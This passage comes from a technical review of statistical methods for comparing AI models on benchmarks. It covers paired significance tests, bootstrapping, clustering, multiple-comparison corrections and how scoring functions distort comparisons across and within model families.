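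Evaluators usually exclude answers they can't parse, and this can undo the counterbalancing. A model that always picks the first option gives 12 answers in StylisticBias, six favourable and six unfavourable. If three of the unfavourable ones are excluded, perhaps because the model declines to call someone poor, its score rises from 0.5 to 6/9, or 0.67. Averaging within each layout before combining the layouts would prevent this, as long as every layout has at least one valid answer.

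Chen and colleagues avoid the imbalance by dropping both answers. They discarded 19.2% of the 6,480 comparisons. Of those discarded, 87.3% were refusals and the rest, about 2% of all comparisons, were inconsistent. They discarded 9% of comparisons for education but 35% for the question about whom to approach. On that question, the share of comparisons they kept also differed between races by about 11 points, so the remaining comparisons don't represent all groups equally.

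### A tie option

Forcing a choice between two equally good options produces an arbitrary answer, so some evaluators allow a tie, but models may choose a tie too often. *GenArena* tested this with pairs of outputs that people had already compared. When people saw a clear winner, the judge model still called a tie in nearly 40% of cases. It picked the right winner in 54.9% of these pairs with the tie option and 83.9% without it.

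That 29-point difference depends on counting every tie as an error. If each tie earned half a point, the first figure would be about 74%, and forcing a choice would add about 10 points. The ties also carried some information, since the model called a tie in 65% of the pairs that people considered equal. GenArena attributes the unnecessary ties to laziness, but a model that calls a tie when the evidence is weak would behave the same way.

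GenArena's own method requires the model to pick a winner in every answer, but records a tie if the model's choice changes when the two options are shown in reverse order. Ties therefore depend on the model's choices rather than on how readily it reports uncertainty. A model with a strong position bias will still produce many ties.

Forcing a choice has little effect on some bias scores. In a test described earlier, Hirota and Boone's team used a language model to judge which users had received the more technical explanation. The average bias was 4.71 when the judge could call a tie and 4.68 when it couldn't. Their score measures how far the groups' shares of wins are from equal, so it doesn't change if ties reduce every group's wins by the same proportion. The check was small, and because the ties came from the judge, it doesn't show what would happen if the tested models could decline to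 choose.

An encoder's cosine similarities for the two options almost never match exactly, so the evaluator would have to decide how close counts as a tie, and that threshold would determine how often ties occur.

### Pairwise choices and single ratings

Despite these errors, GenArena's comparison of the two methods mostly favours choosing over rating. On EditScore-Bench, the judge has to predict which of two edited images people preferred:

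| Judge | Each image rated alone | Choice between the two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 58.3% | 83.7% | +25.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 53.4% | 75.0% | +21.6 |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 68.3% | 87.2% | +18.9 |
| UnifiedReward, trained as a judge | 75.0% | 73.3% | −1.7 |

The advantage was smaller on other tests. Qwen3-VL gained 11.4 points on generated images and 4.5 on one of the two video sets. UnifiedReward's loss was the study's only exception, and that model still did better with pairs on the other four tests.

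Choices were also more stable than ratings. GenArena ran the same judge five times and measured how consistent its answers were using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On EditScore-Bench, alpha was 0.58 for ratings and 0.71 for choices. Coarse ratings may explain part of the difference in accuracy, because neither image wins when both get a 7.

Seeing both images can help even when the scores are fine-grained. Zhu and Hirsch's team trained small networks on the embeddings of one fixed encoder. A network that scored each design alone predicted 58.3% of the designers' preferences, and one that took in both designs at once predicted 61.1%. The second network can use a rule such as "prefer this design if its text is legible and the other's isn't", which the difference between two separate scores generally can't express. This gain of 2.8 points is much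 smaller than the gains in GenArena, so most of GenArena's gains probably came from the prompted models' trouble with rating scales.

These results are a problem for studies that have some models rate images one at a time and others choose between them. GenArena presents its open models as better judges than GPT-5, but GPT-5's 75.5% on EditScore-Bench came from rating each image alone. GLM scored 68.3% when it did the same, 7 points below GPT-5, and moved ahead only when it could compare the images. GPT-5 might also have scored higher if it had compared them. We can't estimate that score by adding the average gain, because the changes for the four models in the table ranged from −2 to +25 points, and the model that scored highest when rating images scored lowest when choosing between them.

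The same question applies to the GPT models in SAGE, which rate each of ten images on a written scale. Choosing among all ten might raise their scores, but judging which edit people prefer is a different skill from recognising the right sense of a word, and order effects are a greater risk with ten positions than with two. The open models in SAGE could take the same rotated ten-image prompt. Running it on both groups would show how much of GPT-5.6's lead remains when neither group rates images one at a time.

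## What paired significance tests show

If GPT-5.6 still leads after all the generative models have used the same prompt, the lead could still be luck, because a different set of benchmark items might have suited another model better. Significance tests estimate how large a gap this kind of luck could produce. When two models have answered the same items, the evaluator should compare them item by item. The simplest test of this kind needs only a record of which items each model got right, so it works whether the answer came from a cosine similarity, a probability of "yes" or a generated answer letter.

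### Items on which two models differ

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 340 | 60 |
| A wrong | 35 | 65 |

A's accuracy is 80% and B's is 75%. A test that ignores the pairing treats these as scores on two separate exams. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{500}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{500}}\approx0.026$$

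The gap is 1.9 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large between two equally accurate models, and researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

This calculation includes some luck that can't affect the comparison. An unusually easy set of items would raise both accuracies and leave the gap much the same. The 340 items that both models got right and the 65 that both got wrong don't help to decide which model is better. That leaves 95 discordant items, $b=60$ for A and $c=35$ for B. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The number favouring A would then have a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a variance of $(b+c)/4$. Dividing the distance between $b$ and this mean by the standard deviation gives $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$, and its square is McNemar's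 statistic:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{25^2}{95}=\frac{625}{95}\approx6.6$$

If the two models were equally good, this statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the same 5-point gap is now significant.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* why pairing helps. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing lowers the standard error when two models tend to do well or badly on the same items. In the example, the correlation is 0.46, and pairing lowers the standard error from 2.6 points to 1.9. The correlation may be lower between an encoder and a generative model than between two models of the same family, in which case pairing would help less.

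### Few discordant items, and tables without item results

The chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation when there are few discordant items. The exact test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. If eight discordant items split 7 to 1, the approximation gives p = 0.03 and the exact test gives p = 0.07. With five discordant items, the lowest possible exact p-value is 0.06, from a 5–0 split. *evalci*, a software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items.

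Published tables usually contain accuracies but not the number of discordant items. The accuracies still limit that number, because each discordant item is an error by exactly one model, so there can't be more discordant items than the two models' combined errors. On SAGE's 463 noun items, GPT-5.6-Sol got 388 right and Qwen3-VL-8B got 354. The models made 184 errors in total, so McNemar's statistic is at least $34^2/184=6.3$ and p is at most 0.012, even though the 95% intervals that Kwon and colleagues print for the two models meet at 80.4%. In CompoSET, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 24 of 200 items and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 26, a difference too small to be significant however the passes overlap.

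### Graded scores and repeated answers

McNemar's test needs answers that are right or wrong. Kwon and colleagues use it for Hits@1, but for reciprocal rank they use a paired t-test. If $d_i$ is A's score on item $i$ minus B's, the statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation over the $n$ items. This keeps information that Hits@1 discards. If A ranks the correct image second and B ranks it tenth, both are wrong for Hits@1, but the reciprocal ranks differ by 0.4.

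The paired bootstrap works for almost any metric. The evaluator draws 500 items at random from the 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn item keeps both models' results. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the gaps between the two models' scores form an interval, which in the example runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. Drawing items separately for each model would ignore the pairing and give a wider interval, from about −0.2 to 10.2.

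Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used the bootstrap to compare two training runs of a model on 500 programming tasks. Without pairing, the difference could not be distinguished from noise. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors from zero, and this rose to 3.5 when each run's results were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

Asking a generative model each question several times and averaging the results reduces noise, because the model can answer the same item differently each time. In a retest for *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5 judged 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but changed its verdict on seven of the 18. A fixed encoder doesn't vary like this, so when it is compared with a model that samples its answers, all of this noise comes from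 the sampling model.

A gap that isn't significant may still be real if the benchmark is small. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 items to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, assuming the scores have no such random variation. If 19% of the items are discordant, as in the example, a benchmark with right-or-wrong scores would need about 1,650 items, while Winoground has 400.

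### Items that share a scene

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. In CompoSET, about 22 items share each of the 80 scenes, so a confusing scene may cause failures in many of them. Delisle and Perona therefore ran a clustered bootstrap, which draws whole scenes instead of single items. They report that this widened the encoders' intervals by 27 to 71%, but the upper ends of all 22 intervals stayed below the chance level of 16.7%.

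For the largest SigLIP-2 model, the clustered interval runs from 12.4% to 15.5%, which is as wide as an ordinary interval for 1,776 independent items would be. The narrower intervals in the comparison therefore probably come from counting each item's short, medium and long captions as separate observations.

Clustering can matter more than this. Miller reports that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For a paired comparison, the evaluator clusters the differences between the models:

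$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the scenes or passages. A scene that is equally hard for both models mostly cancels out, but one that only a single model copes with does not. Bias benchmarks often have the same structure. StylisticBias has 15,726 images made from 500 faces, so an evaluator should resample faces. Treating every edited image as new evidence would probably make the results look more certain than they are.

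### Many pairs of models

SAGE's 16 models form 120 pairs. If all 16 were equally good, an evaluator who tested every pair at the 0.05 level would still expect about six significant gaps. Holm's correction limits the chance of one or more such false findings to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the first is below 0.05/120, the second below 0.05/119, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

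Chandrahas applied this correction to a published table of nine language models on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were no longer significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an uncorrected p of about 0.03. The correction covered all 36 pairs of models because readers of a ranking look for interesting gaps among all pairs. But the results for individual questions weren't public, so the tests were unpaired, and paired tests might have confirmed more of the gaps.

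Another method builds confidence intervals that hold for every pair at once. Li and Ni did this in *Measured or Real?* (2026) for 15 language models under two prompt settings. A gap had to be 3.5 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96.

Bias benchmarks can involve even more tests. Comparing every pair of VLBiasBench's 17 models in each of its four story categories takes 544. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Holm's, since it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) applied it to ten tests of gender bias in image generators and found no significant difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 in the share of images showing men (p = 0.79), but the later SDXL showed significantly more men than either.

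### Differences between bias gaps

An accuracy gap is a difference between two groups, so a claim that one model's gap is larger than another's needs a test of the difference between the gaps, not a separate test of each gap against zero. For example, on VisoGender's photographs of one person, GIT's 7-point gap is significant and FILIP's 6-point gap is not. The gaps are almost the same size, though in opposite directions. FILIP's result is less certain mainly because its accuracy is only 41%, and accuracies in the middle of the range vary more by chance than those near 100%.

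The mistake is just as easy to make when both gaps are in the same direction. Suppose A's gap is 8 points and B's is 5, each with a standard error of 3.5. A's gap is significant (p = 0.02) and B's is not (p = 0.15). But the difference between the gaps is 3 points, and if the two estimates are independent, its standard error is $3.5\sqrt2\approx4.9$, so the p-value for the difference is about 0.54.

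If both models saw the same photographs, the evaluator can keep the pairing. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only A is right about photograph $i$, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two accuracy gaps is then

$$\Delta_A-\Delta_B=\bar d_{\text{men}}-\bar d_{\text{women}}$$

with standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{men}}^2}{n_{\text{men}}}+\frac{s_{\text{women}}^2}{n_{\text{women}}}}$$

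where each $s$ is the standard deviation of $d_i$ in that group. The models are paired within each photograph, while the photographs of men and women remain separate samples.

Some studies edit each photograph into two versions, one showing a man and the other a woman. Each photograph gives one value, $D_i=d_{i,\text{man}}-d_{i,\text{woman}}$, and a sign-flip test can check whether the average differs from zero. The evaluator reverses the signs of randomly chosen values thousands of times and counts how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original average. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, use this test for another difference between differences. They blurred photographs, added misleading documents to the prompt, or did both. For the model InternVL3, doing both lowered accuracy by 43 points more than the two separate drops combined.

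Testing each model only against itself does not show how models compare with one another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies McNemar's test separately to each of 17 models to see whether it passes a different number of prompts in Chinese than in English. Showing that one model's language gap is larger than another's would require a further test comparing the two gaps. Even then, a significant difference in percentage points could disappear on another scale, such as log-odds.

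### What a small p-value leaves open

A p-value of 0.001 means a gap is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of items, but the scoring function can also produce such a gap. In an extreme case, on Winoground's group score, a model whose four pointwise scores are random passes 1/6 of the items, while a model that guesses in four forced choices passes 1/16. On 400 items, that is about 67 passes against 25. McNemar's statistic would typically be about 21, with p below 0.0001, although neither model uses any information from the images.

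SAGE has a real example. Kwon and colleagues scored GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma3-12B both by the probability of "yes" and by a written rating. The published accuracies set an upper limit on the p-value of each comparison:

| Comparison on 463 noun items | Items right | Largest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini by rating, Gemma by "yes" | 364 and 350 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma, both by "yes" | 374 and 350 | 0.09 |
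| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma, both by rating | 364 and 272 | below 0.000001 |
| Gemma by "yes", Gemma by rating | 350 and 272 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4.1-mini by "yes", GPT-4.1-mini by rating | 374 and 364 | 0.47 |

The p-values are probably much smaller, because models tend to fail on the same items. But even in the worst case, the two Gemma3-12B rows differ significantly, although they are for the same model. If the rows had different model names, a reader would conclude that one model was clearly better.

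The same caution applies to the tests across model types. On SAGE's verb items, CLIP scores 43.7, Gemma3-12B 59.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol 74.3, and Kwon and colleagues report p below 0.00001 for every pair. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for the gaps, but differences in scoring could contribute to them, because each model has its own scoring function. In an easier version of the test, where the correct image was the photograph the caption originally described, all three scored between 91 and 92. This shows that the different scoring functions don't always produce a gap, though scores this high leave little room for one.

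Changing the scoring method can reverse which of two models is significantly better. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 text models on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, one correct and one incorrect. They scored each model on how often it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability, and again on how often it chose the correct sentence when asked. Lapa, a version of Gemma 3 with further training on Ukrainian, beat the original Gemma by 88.9% to 80.1% on probability but lost by 75.8% to 84.6% when asked. Both gaps are significant in a paired test, regardless of how much the two models' errors overlap.

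Babarytskyi and colleagues don't trust the second result, because when they swapped the sentences, Lapa almost never chose the same sentence again and Gemma did so only 19% of the time. The p-values were tiny in both cases, so they didn't reveal this problem. The researchers also compared the two methods within each of four other models that answered more consistently. Three showed no significant difference. The fourth, Gemma-3-4B, did (p = 0.002). It was right only by probability on 10.4% of the pairs and only when asked on 6.9%.

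In bias studies, the choice of test material can have a similar effect. Gupta and Brown found that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men in 68.5% of its pictures of five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the open models (p < 0.001). But they used one prompt wording for GPT-image-1 and five for the open models. The occupations were also those on which the open models had shown the most stereotyping, which favours any model whose strongest stereotypes concern other occupations. Gupta and Brown call the comparison exploratory.

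Adding items to a benchmark shrinks the random error in the gap between two models' scores but not the part of the gap caused by the scoring function, so even a small scoring effect becomes statistically significant on a large enough benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows a related effect for models that grade other models' answers. Standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53 to 70% too small, and the confidence intervals based on them missed the true value more often as the number of items grew.

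### Crossing models with scoring functions

To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can score every model with several functions on the same items. A simple way to describe the results is

$$y_{ims}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_m+\gamma_s+(\beta\gamma)_{ms}+\varepsilon_{ims}$$

where $y_{ims}$ is the result of model $m$ on item $i$ under scoring function $s$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\alpha_i$ stands for how easy the item is, $\beta_m$ for the model's general level, and $\gamma_s$ for a change that the scoring function causes in all models equally. The interaction $(\beta\gamma)_{ms}$ is the extra gain or loss of one model under one function, and $\varepsilon_{ims}$ is everything else. A change shared by all models leaves their gaps as they were. If the interaction is large, the size of a gap depends on the scoring function, and the ranking may too.

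With two models and two scoring functions, the interaction is the change in the gap between the models from one function to the other. GPT-4.1-mini leads Gemma3-12B by 24 noun items when both are scored by "yes" and by 92 when both write ratings. The gap therefore changes by 68 items, or about 15 points. The standard error of this change can't exceed 6.6 points however the answers overlap, so p is at most about 0.03. These results support the claim that the size of the lead depends on the scoring function, although GPT-4.1-mini is ahead under both. In the Ukrainian study, switching from probability scoring to asking the model changed accuracy by between −24 and +10 points, depending on the model.

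With more models and functions, evaluators can fit a mixed model, which estimates all these effects together and treats the items as a sample from a larger population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, partly because they also estimate the difficulty of each item. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) fits a simple mixed model, but only as a description, and compares the language models with paired tests.

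Averaging each model's results over the scoring functions would give a single ranking that can hide reversals. On a science exam, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead. Across four benchmarks, averaging produced a single winner for 15 of 16 such reversals. Li and Ni recommend averaging over details that the reported result doesn't name, such as the exact wording of the instructions, and reporting results separately for each setting it does name. By that rule, "accuracy by written rating" and "accuracy by caption likelihood" are separate results. Messing also treats the scoring method as a deliberate choice and says evaluators should report its effect next to the score.

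The crossed table for all three model types has empty cells because CLIP can't write a rating and GPT-5.6 returned no probabilities in SAGE. An evaluator can't fill those cells from other models' results when an interaction is as large as the one between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma3-12B. Forced choice comes closest to a column that all three types share, although only the generative models see the options together.

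## When comparisons within a family are safe and when comparisons across types hold

Most published tables give each model one score, so an evaluator can't fit the crossed model to them. The same equation still helps to judge which rows to compare. Averaged over the items, the scores of two models A and B under the same scoring function $s$ differ by

$$\bar y_{As}-\bar y_{Bs}=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\big[(\beta\gamma)_{As}-(\beta\gamma)_{Bs}\big]$$

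where $\beta$ is again a model's ability and $\beta\gamma$ its interaction with the scoring function. The common effect $\gamma_s$ drops out, which is the main argument for comparing models within a family. The interaction stays in, so the comparison also assumes that the scoring function suits both siblings about equally well. If B has a different scoring function $t$, the difference contains $\gamma_s-\gamma_t$ as well, and one score per model can't separate that from ability.

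### Errors that siblings share

For yes-or-no outcomes, an error that affects two models in the same family equally can still change the size of the gap between them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) derive this for programs that detect refusals in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Suppose two models refuse 80% and 70% of harmful requests, and a detector finds 60% of all refusals and raises no false alarms. The measured rates are 48% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the first model still has the higher rate. If the detector instead finds 60% of the first model's refusals and 75% of the second's, the measured rates are 48% and 52.5%, and the second model wrongly appears more cautious.

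Abbas and colleagues made a very close comparison within a family by testing the same text model before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. SmolLM2-1.7B had to choose between a correct answer and an invented one on 2,000 items. When each answer was scored by its average log-likelihood, 4-bit quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points. With summed log-likelihoods, the change was 0.8 points. When the prompt listed the answers by letter, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 after averaging over both answer orders. All of these changes except the 0.8-point one were significant, so scoring both versions the same way did not guarantee even the right sign for the difference between them.

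### CLIP models with the same training objective

Dual encoders are well suited to comparisons within a family, because evaluators can score every model in the family by cosine similarity with the same captions. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP with the same two sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version trained with the same objective. The OpenCLIP models were trained on either 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection.

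In one test, the models matched about 11,000 face portraits to captions, some of which referred to crime. The gender skew is the relative difference between the rates for men and women. For example, rates of 12% and 8% give a skew of 0.5, because 12% is 50% higher than 8%. Al Sahili and colleagues call this Max Skew, but it isn't the logarithmic MaxSkew used for search results. The last column shows the gap in percentage points, which can be calculated from the skew and the overall rate because the set has equal numbers of men and women.

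| Model | Portraits matched to crime | Gender skew | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 8% | 1.19 | 6.0 points |
| CLIP, large | 13% | 0.23 | 2.7 points |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs, small | 6% | 0.45 | 2.2 points |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs, large | 3% | 2.18 | 3.1 points |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs, small | 5% | 1.07 | 3.5 points |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs, large | 3% | 2.65 | 3.4 points |

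The larger CLIP model treats men and women more equally than the smaller one on both measures, and its skew is also lower on a second set of photographs (0.20 versus 1.09). Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that skew increases with size in OpenCLIP, but this conclusion is less secure. Of the two OpenCLIP models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, the larger has more than twice the skew but about the same gap in points, because it chooses crime captions less often. On the second set of photographs, the larger model has the lower skew.

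Models in the same family can also differ in more than one respect, even when they share a scoring function. The larger encoders received images of 336 by 336 pixels and the smaller ones 224 by 224, so they differ in resolution as well as size.

Ghate and colleagues fitted a mixed model to 3,406 embedding-association effect sizes from 131 CLIP models, enough to estimate several influences together. The training dataset predicted the effect sizes, while the number of parameters, the architecture and the amount of data had no significant effect. This study and the one by Al Sahili and colleagues can both be right about model size, because its effect may average out near zero if it lowers bias in one line of models and raises it in another. They agree less about data. Al Sahili and colleagues regard the source of the data as the main driver of bias, but Ghate and colleagues found nearly the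 same coefficients for OpenAI's dataset and LAION, 0.35 and 0.33 above a reference dataset.

The highest coefficient, 0.61, belongs to a dataset filtered with a neural network to improve accuracy. Ghate and colleagues take this as evidence that such filtering makes bias worse. Part of the 0.61 may instead reflect more capable models, because the regression doesn't control for accuracy and effect sizes tend to rise with ability for harmless associations too.

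### Larger and smaller siblings in SAGE

SAGE, the benchmark of ambiguous words, has four families in two sizes, each with one scoring function. These are the shares of items on which the correct image ranked first:

| Family | Nouns | Verbs | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, 0.3B to 1B | 76.0 to 74.7 | 51.4 to 51.2 | 51.6 to 53.5 |
| InternVL 3.5, 2B to 8B | 55.1 to 66.1 | 67.2 to 59.5 | 44.8 to 51.1 |
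| Gemma 3, 4B to 12B | 57.9 to 75.6 | 51.2 to 59.3 | 58.5 to 62.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 62.2 to 76.5 | 54.1 to 52.4 | 54.9 to 64.5 |

The larger model does better or shows no significant change everywhere except on InternVL's verbs, where the smaller one leads by 7.7 points, a difference that Kwon and colleagues report as significant. This is odd because InternVL 3.5-2B has the lowest score of all 16 models on nouns and on named entities but the highest of any open model on verbs. It may be strong on verbs, or scoring by the probability of "yes" may happen to favor it on these items. Only scoring both models with a second function could help to tell which.

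Gemma 3 has also been scored with a second function, in an earlier study whose results Kwon and colleagues reprint. That study showed models all ten images at once and asked them to pick one. Gemma's 4B and 12B versions both scored 29.8 on the nouns, while the 27B version scored 74.7. Judged by these scores, tripling the size from 4B to 12B appears to make no difference. But when models see one image at a time and are scored by the probability of "yes", the 12B version leads the 4B version by 17.7 points.

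Small details of the prompt matter less, but they can still reverse close siblings. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied the labels of the options, the punctuation after each label and the separator between options. That made 48 formats with the same meaning, and the researchers rotated the options to cancel order effects. On V\*Bench, a test with high-resolution photographs, the accuracies were:

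| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest | Formats in which it beats its sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 77.4% | 81.7% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8% | 45.1% | 47.7% | 48 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% | 48 |

Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the variation to the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Some tokenizers fuse the bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the letter the model should repeat never appears as a separate token in its prompt. Models with such tokenizers often lose accuracy in these formats. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer and so are affected similarly, but models from different families may not. The effect of format was much larger across families. On another benchmark,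 changing the format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-lowest to first and changed its score by nearly 50 points.

### Siblings that can't use the format

The interaction is largest when one sibling can use the answer format and the other can't. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for testing text models, compare two ways to score multiple-choice questions. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to give the right letter. In the cloze format, the evaluator scores each answer separately by its likelihood as a continuation of the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25%, siblings compare as follows:

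| Siblings | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B to 6.7B | 24.1% to 26.6% | 31.4% to 44.6% |
| OLMo-7B to its later version, 0424 | 27.2% to 66.9% | 46.4% to 51.2% |
| Llama 2, 7B to 13B | 52.6% to 67.3% | 54.2% to 56.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 79.3% to 93.7% | 57.1% to 69.0% |

Lettered scores show little of the progress from the small Pythia to the large one, because both models score close to chance. Cloze scores show little of the difference between the two Llama 2 models. The two versions of OLMo-7B differ by 40 points in one format and by 5 in the other, and the later version's training explains much of this. On the MMLU exam, that version scored at chance with letters until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already rising. Part of its gain after that came from learning to answer with a letter.

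OLMES therefore has evaluators run both formats and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a later report on the same line of models, adopts this rule for most of its multiple-choice tasks. The rule prevents an unfamiliar format from hiding what a small model knows, but it can also mean that models in the same family are scored in different ways, which family comparisons were meant to avoid. On ARC-Challenge, the rule selects the cloze score for Llama 2 7B (54.2%) and the lettered score for Llama 2 13B (67.3%), so the 13-point gap is between scores from different formats. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing both scores, which they already have.

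### One exam with three implementations

In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three commonly used programs computed the "MMLU score" differently. The original program compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, and it gave LLaMA-65B 63.6%. Stanford's HELM takes the model's most probable next token and marks it wrong unless it is the right letter, which gave 63.7%. The leaderboard's program, the Harness, compared the likelihoods of the full answers, including their text, and gave 48.8%.

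| Difference in accuracy | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B minus LLaMA-7B | 28.5 points | 29.8 points | 14.6 points |
| Falcon-40B minus Falcon-7B | 30.4 points | 29.3 points | 17.7 points |
| LLaMA-65B minus Falcon-40B | 7.8 points | 6.6 points | −3.9 points |

All four sizes of LLaMA keep their order in all three programs, but the gap between the largest and the smallest is roughly half as large in the Harness. The order of models from the two different families changes between programs. We would expect this if models in the same family had similar interactions with the scoring program and models from different families didn't, though with so few models it could partly be luck.

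The maintainers later changed the Harness to match the original, but the problem remains. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes four ways to score the open model Qwen3-14B on MMLU questions. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%. It read the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of a chat reply, where the model did not reliably put its answer. Ranking a family of models by this method would mostly measure which ones start their replies with an answer letter.

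### Bias scores and unequal accuracy

Models of different sizes in the same family usually differ in accuracy, and many bias scores change with accuracy even if the bias stays the same. For instance, a fixed preference for "his" produced a much larger gap in a weak model than in a strong one.

Measuring reliance on text has the same difficulty. In *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave 18 vision-language models 7,000 chemistry questions that people can't answer without the picture, then asked them again without it. Their bias score is accuracy without the picture divided by accuracy with it. Between the 1B and 78B versions of InternVL3, accuracy without the picture rises from 15.3% to 21.1%, but accuracy with it rises faster, from 33.6% to 62.4%. The bias score therefore falls from 0.46 to 0.34, which makes the larger model seem less dependent on text even though it does better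 without the picture.

Kukreja and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign that a model exploits the text, but also conclude that larger models exploit it more effectively. The figures allow either reading. The ratio measures how much of a model's score came from the text, and the 21.1% measures how well it can answer blind. Readers can get both from the two accuracies.

### When "family" means "proprietary"

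Kwon and colleagues claim that comparisons are consistent within the proprietary family, which consists of six OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, three versions of GPT-5.6 and two of GPT-6. All six write their ratings in response to the same prompt, so the effect of the rating method that is common to all of them cancels when they are compared. But "proprietary" describes how outsiders access a model and doesn't imply a shared tokenizer, training method or way of using rating scales. If the table also included Claude and Gemini, the proprietary family would cover three companies.

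This weaker match matters when gaps are small. GPT-5.6-Sol beats the newer GPT-6-Sol by 0.9 points on nouns, 3.9 on verbs and 2.8 on named entities. Switching from "yes" probabilities to written ratings lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores on these sets by 1 to 4 points and Gemma3-12B's by 12 to 17. If GPT-6-Sol gave the same round number to several images more often than GPT-5.6-Sol did, ties alone could explain gaps of this size. The gaps are therefore weak evidence that the newer model understands ambiguous words less well.

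### Comparing each model with itself

Scores from different model types can still be informative if each model first serves as its own control. In the easier version of SAGE's verb test, where the correct image is the captioned photograph, CLIP, Gemma3-12B and GPT-5.6-Sol scored about the same. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the verb with a phrase such as "does something", all three stayed above 90%. The models could usually identify the photograph from the people and objects in the caption, without the verb.

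Kwon and colleagues then replaced the correct photograph with another that shows the same sense of the verb, usually with different people, objects and surroundings. They also ran this version with and without the verb.

| Model | With the verb | Without the verb | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.7% | 40.3% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma3-12B | 59.3% | 41.1% | 18.2 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.3% | 41.3% | 33.0 points |

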